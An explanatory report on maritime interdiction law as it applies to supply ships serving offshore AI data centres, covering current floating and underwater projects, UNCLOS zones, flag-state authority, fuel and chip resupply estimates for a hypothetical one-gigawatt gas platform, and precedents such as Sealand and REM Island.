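# Maritime Interdiction Law and the Resupply of Offshore AI Data Centres

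## Offshore data centres, supply ships and authority at sea

Maritime interdiction means stopping, boarding, searching, diverting or seizing a ship or its cargo. Navies and coastguards interdict pirates and smugglers, and since 2003 a group of states has cooperated through the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) to interdict shipments connected with weapons of mass destruction. Companies now plan to put AI data centres at sea, and some of these would depend on ships for fuel. For example, a liquefied natural gas (LNG) carrier might be on the open ocean, several days out of port, bound for a floating data centre that burns the gas for electricity. If a government elsewhere wants to shut down the data centre and one of its warships comes alongside, the warship's captain needs to know whether she may stop the carrier, and on what authority.

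No state has publicly interdicted supplies to a data centre at sea, so the law on doing so comes partly from settled rules about ships and partly from analogies to cases about weapons, drugs and war. An offshore compute platform is any ship, barge or fixed or floating structure at sea that houses AI servers. The carrier's destination, here called the example platform, is a hypothetical gas-powered data centre of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), far from any coast and unlike any that exists today.

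### What exists in late 2026

As of late 2026, nobody has publicly reported an AI data centre operating beyond national jurisdiction, which here means more than 200 nautical miles from every coast. Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon, has come closest. Its "node" is a steel buoy on top of a long hollow tube. Waves drive seawater up the tube into a pressurised reservoir, and the water runs out through a turbine to power processors on board, which send their results to shore by satellite. The node has no anchor or cable, and a cut-out in its hull lets the waves propel it.

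Panthalassa's newest unit, Ocean 3, was in Everett, Washington, for final checks and had not yet gone to sea when the Wall Street Journal reported on it late in the year (*A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific*, reprinted in Hindustan Times). Ocean 3 should generate about 30 kilowatts, which would run some forty of Nvidia's H100 chips at 700 watts each, with almost nothing left for cooling or networking. The company plans its first commercial model, Ocean 4, for 2027, at about 200 kilowatts. Matching the example platform would take 5,000 of them at full output. OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) reported that Panthalassa had raised more than $300 million during the year and had opened an assembly-line factory in Washington state on 6 November. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026)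 describes a design for deep ocean hundreds of miles from any coast, and singles out the southern Pacific for its almost unbroken waves.

Mocean Energy, in Scotland, has a similar idea but has made less progress so far. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reports that Mocean's trial unit produced about 10 kilowatts over 13 months at sea. The company now talks of 500-kilowatt nodes, clusters of up to 100 megawatts and a total of one gigawatt within five years. Its managing director told the trade magazine Offshore that farms "sited in national waters" would give a country its own computing capacity, which is nearly the opposite of escaping governments.

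The projects that have customers or are under construction sit close to land. Keppel, a Singapore infrastructure company, is building a four-storey floating centre at Loyang, on Singapore's coast. w.media's *Singapore's floating data center kicks off construction in Q1 2026* (2026) describes the substations, offices and diesel tanks on the onshore half of the site, and Young (2026), in *Keppel eyes constrained markets as next frontier of data centre growth*, reported that customers had already taken all of the capacity. Seatrium, a Singapore shipbuilder, has designed a barge without engines that would be moored to a jetty and carry six self-contained modules. Bureau Veritas, a classification society (a body that checks ships and marine structures against technical rules), gave the design "approval in principle" in July (Bureau Veritas, *Seatrium's Floating Data Center*, 2026). This approval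 covers feasibility and does not mean that anyone has ordered the barge. MarineLink's *Bureau Veritas Gives Blessing to Seatrium's 30MW Floating Data Center* adds that Seatrium is working on versions of 100 megawatts and more.

China has gone furthest in operating offshore data centres, though its centres are underwater. Kshetri's *AI Companies Look to the Ocean* describes a $226 million centre off Shanghai that runs on offshore wind and is cooled by seawater. Chinese press reports in 2025 put its planned capacity at 24 megawatts. Microsoft tested 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney in 2018. They failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable servers on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

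Aikido Technologies, one of two American start-ups that fall somewhere in between, wants to build servers into the hull of a floating wind turbine. A small prototype is planned for the North Sea at the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US startup plans to build data centers inside ocean-based wind turbines* (2026). The Norwegian test site has confirmed the plan in Opheim's notice, *Aikido to Realize World-First AI-Wind Hybrid at METCentre*. The full-size version would pair 10 to 12 megawatts of computing with a turbine of 15 to 18 megawatts or more, and a farm of them could exceed one gigawatt, according to North American Clean Energy's *Aikido Launches Offshore Datacenter Technology to Deploy GW-scale, Sovereign AI Compute*.

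Atomarine's plan is the closest real project to the example platform. Its computing barges would have a separate power ship moored alongside. LNG carriers would supply that ship at first, and the company hopes to replace it with a nuclear one later. Tom's Hardware's *Startup plans to put nuclear-powered data centers in the sea* reported that the barges could go anywhere, "even in international waters". Atomarine's own site, *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*, advertises deployment anywhere on Earth, but its summary describes coastal waters and a connection to shore. The site shows a campus growing from one barge to six, or 450 megawatts, which is less than half the example platform's power. Atomarine is a young company. ServerNews' *Атомные плавучие ЦОД Atomarine получат SMR мощностью 150 МВт* (2026), from a Russian trade site, reported a seed round of $19 million in November, and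 the same site's *Seatrium намерена построить 30-МВт прибрежный ЦОД* (2026) gave 2028 as the target for a first gas-powered centre.

| Project | Size | Power | Location | Status, late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panthalassa, Ocean 3 | about 30 kW | waves | Pacific, unanchored | in port, final checks | Hindustan Times |
| Keppel | 25 MW | substations and diesel tanks ashore | Loyang, Singapore | under construction, due 2028 | w.media |
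| Seatrium | 30 MW | generators on the barge | at a jetty | approved concept | MarineLink |
| Aikido prototype | 100 kW | floating wind turbine | North Sea, off Norway | launch planned by end of 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Atomarine | 75–100 MW a barge | gas, later nuclear | unsettled | design | Atomarine |
| Shanghai centre | 24 MW planned | offshore wind | under water off Shanghai | in full operation since May 2026 | Kshetri |

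Discussions of computing on the high seas almost always mention the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, which Del Complex announced in 2023 as a barge with 10,000 H100 chips, its own security force and, supposedly, the makings of a sovereign state. Its marketing promised freedom from regulatory oversight. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* found that Del Complex called itself an "Alternate Reality Corporation" and did not seem to be a real company. The cluster is best read as a publicity concept and probably does not belong in the table. Its legal theory was also poor. A barge that renounces every national flag becomes a stateless vessel, meaning a ship with no valid nationality, rather than a country, and warships have more freedom to board stateless vessels than any others.

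### Zones and flags

The law of the sea divides the ocean into zones measured outward from a baseline, normally the low-water line along the coast. Most of the rules come from the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). The United States has never joined it but accepts its navigation rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Internal waters lie on the landward side of the baseline and include ports and most bays. The coastal state has full sovereignty there, and a foreign merchant ship that enters a port comes under local law. The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles seaward of the baseline (a nautical mile is 1,852 metres). The coastal state is also sovereign there, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which lets them sail through as long as they do not prejudice the state's peace, good order or security. Keppel's centre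 falls inside these two zones, so Singapore can decide what reaches it without a special theory of interdiction.

In the contiguous zone, the 12 miles beyond the territorial sea, the coastal state may stop a ship to prevent or punish breaches of its customs, tax, immigration and health laws on its territory or in its territorial sea. It might still be able to stop a ship that left port an hour ago carrying chips in breach of an export ban.

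The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) extends up to 200 nautical miles from the baseline. Within it, the coastal state controls fishing, seabed minerals, energy from wind and water, and the building and use of installations for economic purposes. It does not have sovereignty over the water, and foreign ships can sail through almost as freely as on the high seas. A coastal state can therefore forbid a data centre inside a wind farm in its EEZ, but that power alone does not let it stop a foreign freighter passing the wind farm on its way elsewhere.

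A coastal state has exclusive rights to the resources of its continental shelf, the seabed off its coast. These rights extend to 200 miles, or farther where the continental margin does, usually up to 350 miles. They do not change the legal status of the water above. A platform could therefore float on the high seas while anchored to a state's shelf, and lawyers would have to work out what authority that state had over it.

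Everything past the EEZs is high seas, which cover nearly two-thirds of the ocean. All states may navigate there, lay cables and build the installations that international law permits, but none may claim territory. Developers and journalists often say "international waters" instead, usually meaning anything past 12 miles. An Atomarine barge moored 50 miles off a coast would be in international waters in that sense and still need the coastal state's permission. Panthalassa's "hundreds of miles" could be inside or outside an EEZ, since 200 nautical miles is about 230 ordinary ones. A drifting node might also drift out of an EEZ or into one without anyone on land noticing.

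On the high seas, a ship is under the authority of its flag state, the state where it is registered. Article 92 of UNCLOS makes that authority exclusive, apart from exceptions expressly provided in the convention or another treaty. The rule is much older than the convention. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, treated it as established in the *Lotus* case, which concerned a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. The court nevertheless let Turkey prosecute the French officer, a result that states later reversed by treaty. In return for its authority, the flag state must exercise real control over the ship's safety, crewing and administration.

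The captain in the opening scene may sail close to the carrier and ask over the radio for its name, flag and destination, but she may not order it to stop merely because the answers are unsatisfactory. To board, she needs the flag state's permission, which her government must request, unless an exception applies. The best-known exception, the right of visit in Article 110, lets a warship board on a short list of suspicions, such as piracy or statelessness, which does not include carrying gas to a data centre.

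The carrier's flag is the one that counts here. The platform may fly another flag, and the owner of the gas may live in a third country, but neither fact gives the captain any power over the carrier. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run the three largest ship registries in the world, so the decision may well fall to a government with no stake in AI. A small flag state might resist because its registry's business depends on leaving ships alone, or it might give way quickly to a large state that asks.

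### Why stop the ship, and why not

The case for interdiction rests on the platform's need for deliveries. A data centre on the high seas may be out of reach of every regulator except its flag state, which may not care. But if the platform runs on gas, a navy can shut it down by turning back its fuel ships, without firing on it or boarding it. A government might want this because the platform holds chips that its export controls were meant to keep from certain users, or because the operator is training a model that the government considers dangerous and no law ashore can reach. Diverting a ship is milder than attacking the platform, and the government can reverse it.

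It is less clear how often a government would need such a power. Real developers say they are going to sea for power without a grid connection, free cooling and a site with no neighbours. Hindustan Times lists avoiding permits among the attractions of an unanchored node, and Tom's Hardware makes the same point about Atomarine, but these are mostly permits for land and construction. Only Del Complex advertised escape from AI regulation. A government also has simpler tools when the operator is based in its own country. The US government can regulate an Oregon company's conduct abroad through the company, without sending a warship. Interdiction starts to make sense when the owner and the flag state are both beyond a government's influence and the supplies have already left port.

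Which supplies a navy would need to cut off also depends on the platform's design. Cutting off fuel would disrupt an Atomarine campus running on gas but not a Panthalassa node, which needs no fuel. A navy could stop only replacement chips and parts from reaching wave- or wind-powered platforms, and the computers already on board would keep working until they failed.

Other states would object first on grounds of freedom of navigation. Merchant ships cross the oceans on the understanding that only their own flag state can stop them. A country that stopped a gas carrier because of how its customer used the gas would set a precedent, and rival navies would likely follow it by stopping ships bound for that country's own offshore projects. The large trading nations, which have most of the navies, would lose the most if this happened.

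There is also no agreed ban to enforce. Efforts against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rest on treaties in which most states have promised not to acquire, or not to spread, them. No comparable treaty forbids running AI servers at sea or training a model above some size. The gas is an ordinary commercial good, and in most of the world so are the chips. A government that stopped the carrier would be enforcing its own policy against people who had never agreed to it. Supporters of interdiction can answer that law often lags behind technology and that a dangerous model could do harm before any treaty was ready. That may be a good reason to negotiate a treaty quickly, but it does not give the captain a legal basis for stopping the carrier today.

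Ships under a state's protection are dangerous to stop. The flag state could treat an unauthorised boarding as an unlawful use of force, and a state that backs the platform might send an escort, which would be immune from any other state's authority on the high seas. In May 2025 Estonia's navy tried to stop the *Jaguar*, a tanker sailing to Russia without a valid flag. Russia sent a fighter jet, which crossed into Estonian airspace, and the tanker sailed on. Estonia had a better legal argument than the captain in the opening scene would have, since a ship without a flag has no flag state to protect it. Fighting aboard an LNG carrier would also be dangerous, and a successful boarding could cut off gas that the people living on the platform may depend on for light and drinking water.

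## Working out what the platform must be sent and how often

Whether a navy could shut down a data centre by stopping its supply ships depends on how many ships must come and when. A government that misses one gas carrier may get another chance within weeks, but the chips may all arrive on a single voyage.

### The example platform and its three ships

The example platform generates one gigawatt of electricity from natural gas and uses all of it on site. It floats at a fixed mooring on the high seas, beyond every state's continental shelf, so no coastal government has a claim to the water around it or the seabed below. The ocean there is usually kilometres deep, which would make mooring expensive, but in this example the operator has managed it.

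Three commercial ships serve the platform. The first is an LNG carrier that holds 174,000 cubic metres, a common size for new carriers. The second is a heavy cargo ship that brings the server racks (cabinets of computers) when the platform opens. The third is a small supply vessel that brings spare parts, food and relief crew. Its monthly schedule is a guess based on the offshore oil industry, where crews commonly work two to four weeks at a stretch.

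The gas is stored beside the platform in floating storage and regasification units. Each unit is a ship, often a converted LNG carrier, that holds the gas as a liquid at about −160°C and warms it back into gas as the engines need it. Bureau Veritas says these units can stay in one place for ten to twenty years and carry equipment for loading LNG from another ship. In South Africa, the Turkish company Karpowership planned to anchor three of them, each holding 170,000 cubic metres, to supply floating power stations, according to Daily Maverick (2022). The example platform has two units of that size. With only one, the operator could not unload a full carrier until the tank was empty, and a storm that delayed the carrier would leave the platform without power.

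### The fuel sum

The platform's daily fuel requirement is its daily electrical output divided by the efficiency of its engines and by the energy in a tonne of fuel. A platform generating one gigawatt produces 24,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a day. Engines that turn half the fuel's energy into electricity need 48,000 MWh of heat to produce that, and a tonne of LNG gives about 13.9 MWh of heat (50 megajoules per kilogram).

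1,000 MW × 24 h ÷ 0.5 ÷ 13.9 MWh per tonne ≈ 3,500 tonnes a day

A cubic metre of LNG weighs about 0.45 tonnes, so the platform burns roughly 7,700 cubic metres a day. A full carrier lasts a little over three weeks, so the platform needs about sixteen deliveries a year.

Karpowership's floating power stations offer a check on this. Freight News, a South African trade paper, reported that 125,000 cubic metres of LNG will run a 450-megawatt ship for 18 hours a day over 40 days. That implies an efficiency of about 41%, at which the example platform would need a carrier every 19 days. For a planned 540-megawatt plant in the port of Richards Bay, *Final Environmental Impact Assessment Report* (Read and Hoosen, 2021) gives an expected interval of 20 to 30 days between carriers, with one or two days to unload. Scaled up to a gigawatt, that schedule would mean a delivery every 11 to 16 days. Smaller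 cargoes, or top-ups well before the tanks ran low, could account for the shorter interval. However, a data centre seldom draws its full rated power, and at 80% the interval stretches to four weeks. Three weeks is a reasonable central figure, though two or four would not be surprising.

A single carrier could do all of this work. At 19 knots it covers about 450 nautical miles a day, so it could load gas at a terminal 4,000 miles away, deliver it and return within three weeks. A government watching the platform would then see the same ship on the same route all year, unless the operator chartered others.

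At 100 megawatts the quantities fall by a factor of ten. The platform would burn about 350 tonnes of LNG a day, and one full cargo would last more than seven months.

Diesel holds about 11.9 MWh per tonne, less than LNG. With the same engine efficiency, a gigawatt platform would need about 4,000 tonnes of diesel a day, and a mid-sized tanker's cargo of 50,000 tonnes would last 12 days.

| Platform | Fuel per day | One cargo | Cargo lasts |
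|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, LNG | 3,500 t | 174,000 m³ | about 23 days |
| 100 MW, LNG | 350 t | 174,000 m³ | about 7 months |
| 1 GW, diesel | 4,000 t | 50,000 t | about 12 days |
| 100 MW, diesel | 400 t | 50,000 t | about 4 months |

Diesel is the worse fuel for a gigawatt platform, but it is much easier to obtain because ordinary tankers can carry it and ordinary tanks can store it. Small bunkering tankers, which supply other ships with fuel, often at sea, could keep a 100-megawatt platform running by delivering 5,000 tonnes every 12 days.

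Stopping only LNG carriers might not shut down the platform. Read and Hoosen describe Karpowership's engines as able to burn either gas or heavy fuel oil, although the company intended to use only gas at Richards Bay. An operator with such engines could replace a lost gas cargo with oil. LNG carriers are conspicuous and number only several hundred worldwide, whereas thousands of tankers carry oil products.

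### The first shipload of chips

AI data centres run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers now sell in complete racks. Lenovo's version of Nvidia's current GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws 135 kilowatts, with peaks of 155. Cooling and other equipment also need power. Atomarine expects its seawater-cooled barges to use about 1.1 watts in total for every watt that reaches the computers. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt platform would have about 909 megawatts for computing, enough for about 6,700 racks, or 485,000 GPUs.

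The previous generation's rack weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar. The frame and trays Lenovo lists for the newer rack weigh almost 0.9 tonnes without power supplies, cabling and coolant, so a similar total seems likely. The racks for the whole platform would then weigh about 9,000 tonnes, and the platform burns that weight of gas in under three days. One cargo ship could carry all the racks, with room for network and cooling equipment.

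Newer racks need even less space per gigawatt because each one uses more power. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allots five megawatts to 16 racks, or 3,200 racks per gigawatt. Even if each weighed twice as much as the older model, together they would weigh less than 9,000 tonnes.

The operator might still prefer not to put everything on one ship. At $2 million a rack, the cargo would be worth more than $13 billion, and insurers could insist on spreading it over several voyages.

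The chips may also arrive without a cargo ship. Atomarine plans to build barges of 75 to 100 megawatts in shipyards and tow them to the site. If the yard installed the chips first, a gigawatt of computing would arrive in ten to fourteen slow tows, and a government that wanted to stop the chips would have to stop the barges. Mocean Energy's wave-powered design could keep chips off supply ships. Offshore reports that the operator could remove any unit for a GPU upgrade without disturbing the others, and the upgrade might well take place in port.

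### Spares and replacements

Once the platform is running, it needs replacement parts, and estimates of how many vary widely. The best-known count comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Tom's Hardware reported that over 54 days, GPU faults interrupted the training 148 times and faults in the GPUs' memory another 72 times, or about 9 faults per 100 GPUs a year. At the same rate, the example platform would have around 120 faults a day. Many faults need only a restart, so fewer chips would need replacing.

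Other estimates are both higher and lower than Meta's. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Hoffman and Smith (2026) draw on their experience running GPU fleets at Nvidia and write that a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees daily failures in a fleet of more than 10,000. If that rate is daily, the example platform would have about 48 failures a day, or 3.7% of its GPUs a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites a much higher figure from IBM of 2–5% of hardware a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

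Even the high figures imply light cargoes. Each tray in a GB300 rack holds four GPUs, weighs 29 kilograms and is less than five centimetres thick. If the crew replaced a whole tray for every fault at Meta's rate, the supply vessel would have to bring about 100 tonnes a month, roughly 1% of the original shipment. A single tray could travel by helicopter or fishing boat.

An operator who expected trouble could also bring the spares at the start. Lenovo recommends keeping at least 2% of the number of trays in use as spares on site, which would last the platform about three weeks at the rate just described. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and projected that larger systems would need 5–20% more GPUs than their work requires, to cover failures. Twenty per cent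 extra on the example platform would be about 1,350 racks, which would fit on the same cargo ship. Genco, in *Floating Data Centers*, describes stocking critical spares in advance as normal practice offshore. He is an executive at ABS, a classification society that advises developers of floating data centres.

Genco also expects operators to replace GPUs and servers every few years, while the hull lasts for decades. Replacing them would require a second large shipment, but it is unclear how soon. Tom's Hardware reported an unnamed Google architect's estimate that data-centre GPUs last one to three years. Goedecke collects evidence for longer lives, including a claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Amazon has an interest in its hardware seeming durable, and A100s may not be a good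 guide to newer chips, since each GPU in a GB300 draws 1,100 watts, nearly three times as much as an A100. An operator cut off from new chips could keep running the old ones, even if it fell behind its competitors.

### How long each design would last

The example platform would have about three weeks of gas at full power if a navy turned back the LNG carrier just before it arrived, and about six weeks if the carrier had just unloaded. The operator could make three weeks of gas last seven months by switching off most of the computers and running at a tenth of full power. Training a large model would probably have to stop, but the platform could keep serving an existing model to fewer users. Adding storage would also help, though every extra three weeks at full power would require another converted ship.

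Nuclear power would remove most of these deliveries. A gigawatt reactor uses roughly 25 tonnes of fuel a year, compared with nearly 1.3 million tonnes of LNG for the example platform. Power reactors on land commonly refuel every 18 to 24 months, and Russia's floating nuclear plant, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, can run for about three years without refuelling. A navy that failed to intercept one fuel delivery might wait years for the next, but the crew would need food much sooner.

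| Design | Fuel deliveries | Power after deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, gas | every 3 weeks | 3–6 weeks at full output, 7–15 months at a tenth |
| 100 MW, gas, one storage ship | about every 7 months with a full carrier | up to 7 months |
| Nuclear | every few years | up to a few years, depending on the last refuelling |
| Wave | none | until the machinery fails |

The chips would wear out in all four designs, though slowly. If faults occurred at Meta's rate and each one permanently disabled a GPU, a platform without spares would lose about 9% of its computing power a year, provided technicians could build working trays out of broken ones. If they could not, and each fault put a whole tray out of use, it would lose about 30% a year. Half the chips would be out of use after roughly seven years in the first case and two in the second.

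A government would therefore have about sixteen chances a year to intervene against the example platform by stopping its fuel deliveries, very few against a nuclear platform and none against a wave-powered one. A navy would want to turn a gas carrier back days before it tied up to the storage ship, because of the risk of fire during the transfer. Daily Maverick reported that Karpowership's consultants put the fatal range of a flash fire from an LNG transfer hose at 499 metres, after an earlier estimate of 879.

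The first voyage is by far the best opportunity to intercept chips, because a platform without racks cannot compute anything. A government is also least likely to act then, because the platform has not yet trained a model or served a customer, and officials may not know where the racks are going. After that, apart from an occasional upgrade, chips arrive a few trays at a time on the same boat as the food and the relief crew. Turning that boat back would harm the people on the platform well before it affected the computers, so a navy would have to search it, remove the trays and let it carry on.

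## Establishing the platform's legal status and which state governs it

A government that wants to stop deliveries to a data centre at sea should first find out which state governs it. That state may be able to forbid the deliveries by ordinary regulation, and other governments would need to ask it before sending anyone aboard. The answer depends on what kind of object the platform is and where it floats.

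### Ship, installation or artificial island

UNCLOS has separate rules for ships, for installations and structures, and for artificial islands, but it defines none of these terms. Negotiators tried several times to define "installations" between 1973 and 1982 and failed, according to Oude Elferink (2013), in *Artificial Islands, Installations and Structures*. As a working distinction, he proposes that an artificial island is land built by piling sand, rock or other material on the seabed until it stands above high tide, while an oil rig on steel legs is an installation. By this distinction, a floating data centre cannot be an artificial island, however large. McDonough Monroy, a law-of-the-sea researcher at Ghent University who took Del Complex's barges as a legal test case, instead treats them as floating artificial islands unless they can navigate, in which case they might be ships.

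The line between a ship and an installation is harder to draw. According to Oude Elferink, it may depend on whether the object can propel itself, how it operates, and what activity the rule in question regulates. Because rules regulate different activities, one object can be a ship under one treaty and something else under another. The main treaty on pollution from ships counts platforms as ships, for instance, while UNCLOS distinguishes the two. Russia puts its floating nuclear power plants on its shipping register and under its flag, although the *Akademik Lomonosov* has no propulsion engines and works at a pier. Some lawyers would call such a plant an installation once it is fixed in place, whatever register it is on.

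The example platform's computing barges look like installations because they have no engines and stay at a permanent mooring. Its two gas storage units are more like ships. If they are converted LNG carriers, they probably still have engines and a flag, and could sail away. The platform may therefore be part installation and part ship. That would give a government another way to apply pressure, because the flag state of the storage ships could order them to stop taking on gas even if no state has authority over the barges.

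A Panthalassa node moves with the waves but carries no people or cargo. If it is a ship, it may drift through a foreign EEZ under the same freedom of navigation as a freighter. If it is an installation, the coastal state could require the company to get permission once the node enters its EEZ. The company would probably prefer to call it a ship, but the node might not count as a vessel under American law. In *Lozman v. Riviera Beach* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that a floating home was not a vessel because a reasonable observer would not think it was designed to carry people or things over water.

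### In a coastal state's economic zone

In the EEZ, Article 56 of the United Nations convention gives the coastal state jurisdiction over the "establishment and use" of artificial islands, installations and structures. Under Article 60, only the coastal state may build them, authorise others to build them, or regulate how they operate. This power covers artificial islands built for any purpose, but it covers installations and structures only if they serve the resource uses in Article 56 or "other economic purposes", or may interfere with the coastal state's rights in the zone.

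A commercial data centre probably serves an economic purpose. An operator could argue that "other economic purposes" means activities similar to fishing, drilling or generating wind power, because states created the EEZ to control the sea's resources and a gas-powered barge full of servers uses none of them except seawater for cooling. However, the negotiators knew that industry might move offshore for the space alone. Soons (1974), in *Artificial Islands and Installations in International Law*, described plans for airports, heavy industry, nuclear plants and even cities at sea, many with no direct link to the marine environment. Oude Elferink also explains the limit to economic purposes mainly by the wish of naval powers to place military devices in other states' zones, which does not help a company selling computing time.

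A data centre that a foreign defence ministry ran for its own use would be a harder case. The coastal state could still claim that the centre interfered with fishing or a planned wind farm, and Oude Elferink thinks the wording leaves coastal states some discretion. Where UNCLOS gives neither side the right, they should settle the conflict on the basis of equity under Article 59, so the outcome is hard to predict.

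Once Article 60 applies, the coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over the platform, including over customs, tax, health, safety and immigration. It can require customs clearance for chips landed there, much as it would in a port. In the *M/V Saiga* case of 1999, Guinea had arrested a tanker that had refuelled fishing boats in its EEZ. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which UNCLOS created, held that Guinea could apply its customs law to installations in the zone but not to the rest of it. A coastal state could therefore forbid an LNG carrier to unload at a platform in its EEZ and punish the operator for accepting the gas, but it would have a much weaker claim to stop the carrier 50 miles away.

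The coastal state may also declare a safety zone of up to 500 metres around the platform, which every ship must respect. The zone exists to protect the platform and passing ships from accidents, so using it to enforce an embargo would stretch its purpose. It is also so small that a carrier of the size that serves the example platform, at nearly 300 metres long, would be less than two ship lengths from the platform on entering it. A patrol boat would need to act well outside the zone, where the coastal state's powers are weaker.

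### On the outer shelf and beyond it

Article 80 applies the rules of Article 60, with the necessary changes, to installations on the continental shelf. This matters where a state has not declared an EEZ, or where a platform on the high seas is anchored to a state's outer shelf.

The continental shelf is not an issue for a drifting node, but it may well be for a moored barge, although McDonough Monroy considers it a non-issue for floating islands. Article 81 gives the coastal state the exclusive right to authorise drilling on its shelf for any purpose, so an operator whose moorings need drilled piles would have to ask permission. Some anchors need no drilling, and the dispute would then be over whether a barge held by chains is "on" the shelf. The operator could also argue that a state's shelf rights concern seabed resources, which a data centre does not exploit. No court has decided these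 questions for a floating data centre.

The example platform floats beyond every state's continental shelf, where Article 87 gives states the freedom "to construct artificial islands and other installations permitted under international law" but names no regulator. The International Seabed Authority regulates installations used for deep-seabed mining but has no general power over others. A state that exercises the freedom must show "due regard" for other states' interests. Oude Elferink suggests working out what that requires from the rules for the EEZ and for mining installations. Under that approach, the operator would have to announce the platform's position, maintain permanent warnings of its presence and keep it out of essential sea lanes. These rules do not restrict what ships may bring to it.

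### Who answers for a platform on the high seas

If the operator registers the platform as a ship, the state where it is registered (its flag state) is responsible for it and can forbid deliveries, send inspectors or let another country's navy board it. Some large registries already accept floating oil-production units, so an operator could probably find one willing to take a computing barge. The platform's flag state would have no authority over an LNG carrier registered elsewhere, but it could order the platform not to accept the carrier's cargo.

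If nobody registers the platform, the law is much less clear. McDonough Monroy argues that an artificial island on the high seas remains under the jurisdiction of the state that sets it up. He infers this from Articles 208 and 214 of UNCLOS, which deal with pollution from seabed activities. The inference seems weak, because those articles are addressed to coastal states and a floating data centre carries out no seabed activity. He also assumes that a state set up the platform, when a private company is more likely to have done so.

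The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe took nearly the opposite view before UNCLOS existed. Its *Legal status of artificial islands built on the high sea* (1972) stated that islands built by private owners "do not come under the legal order of any particular State". The Assembly saw this as a source of conflict and asked governments to settle it at the coming UN conference. The conference settled the question for the EEZ and the continental shelf but left the law for the rest of the ocean largely unchanged.

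Governments can still regulate their own nationals, as the United States could with an American operator. European governments used this power against pirate radio. In a 1965 agreement, they promised to punish their own nationals, and anyone on their territory, who provided offshore stations with equipment, supplies or transport. They could cut off a station by prosecuting its suppliers at home, without stopping a foreign ship. A similar agreement could work against a data centre whose suppliers were based in the participating countries, but an operator could avoid it by buying gas elsewhere.

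A platform with no flag and an owner beyond reach might fall under no state's jurisdiction. A navy still could not automatically board it, because the right of visit covers stateless ships and UNCLOS has no matching rule for an installation that belongs to no state. The operator would still be at risk, since no flag state would protest on its behalf, though the crew's governments might if anyone were hurt.

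### Why the platform cannot simply become a state

An operator might try to avoid other states' jurisdiction by declaring independence, as Del Complex proposed. The usual test for statehood, from the 1933 Montevideo Convention, requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The example platform fails at least the first two, because its crew goes home every few weeks and it consists of steel barges. It could not claim the water beneath them either, because Article 89 of UNCLOS bars every state from claiming sovereignty over the high seas.

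Sealand has the best-known claim of this kind, though no state recognises it. It stands on a fort that Britain built off Suffolk during the Second World War, outside what was then a three-mile territorial sea. Roy Bates, a former army officer, occupied the fort and declared it independent in 1967. The following year an English court held that it had no jurisdiction over shots fired from the fort, because the fort lay outside British waters. The judge decided only how far English law reached, though Sealand's supporters have treated the ruling as a kind of recognition. In 1978 a court in Cologne rejected Sealand's claim, holding that a state's territory must be a natural part of the earth's surface and that the handful of people on the fort did not form a people in the legal sense. Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 miles in 1987, which put the fort inside British waters.

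From 2000 a company called HavenCo ran a data centre on Sealand's fort and advertised freedom from other countries' laws. It attracted few customers and closed within a decade.

The platform lacks the population and territory required for statehood, even if its operator argues that a state exists whether or not others recognise it. That position is respectable in legal theory and appears in the Montevideo Convention. Statehood would bring little protection anyway, because under UNCLOS an artificial island or installation has no territorial sea, so foreign warships could still wait just outside a 500-metre safety zone. McDonough Monroy suggests that Del Complex would do better to register its barges with a sympathetic government.

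### What states have done to platforms

The Dutch government raided REM Island, a broadcasting platform in the North Sea, in 1964. The platform stood outside the three-mile territorial sea and broadcast commercial television, which Dutch law did not then allow. Polygoon-Profilti's June newsreel, *Week number 64-25* (1964), shows the platform's helicopter deck and workers driving its steel piles. A hydrofoil carried people to and from the mainland.

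The Dutch government proposed a bill extending Dutch law to installations on its part of the North Sea shelf. *Legal Aspects of Pirate Broadcasting* (Van Panhuys and Van Emde Boas, 1966) reports that critics attacked the first draft so severely that ministers sent the question to their standing committee of international lawyers. The broadcaster obtained five opinions from well-known jurists and sent them to people it thought might be interested. The committee noted that treaties already prohibited broadcasting from the high seas, and suggested that it might therefore not be one of the freedoms of the sea. No treaty forbids AI computing, so a government could not make the same argument against an offshore data centre.

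The law took effect on 5 December 1964, two days after its adoption. It extended Dutch criminal law to anyone who committed an offence on such an installation or in relation to it, and it is still in force, according to Noordzeeloket's *Wet installaties Noordzee* (2024), a Dutch government summary. A decree of 8 December gave the Amsterdam court jurisdiction. That month the owners announced that they had sold the television business to a British company, but the law applied because of the platform's location, regardless of who owned it. Dutch police landed by helicopter on 17 December and shut down the transmitter.

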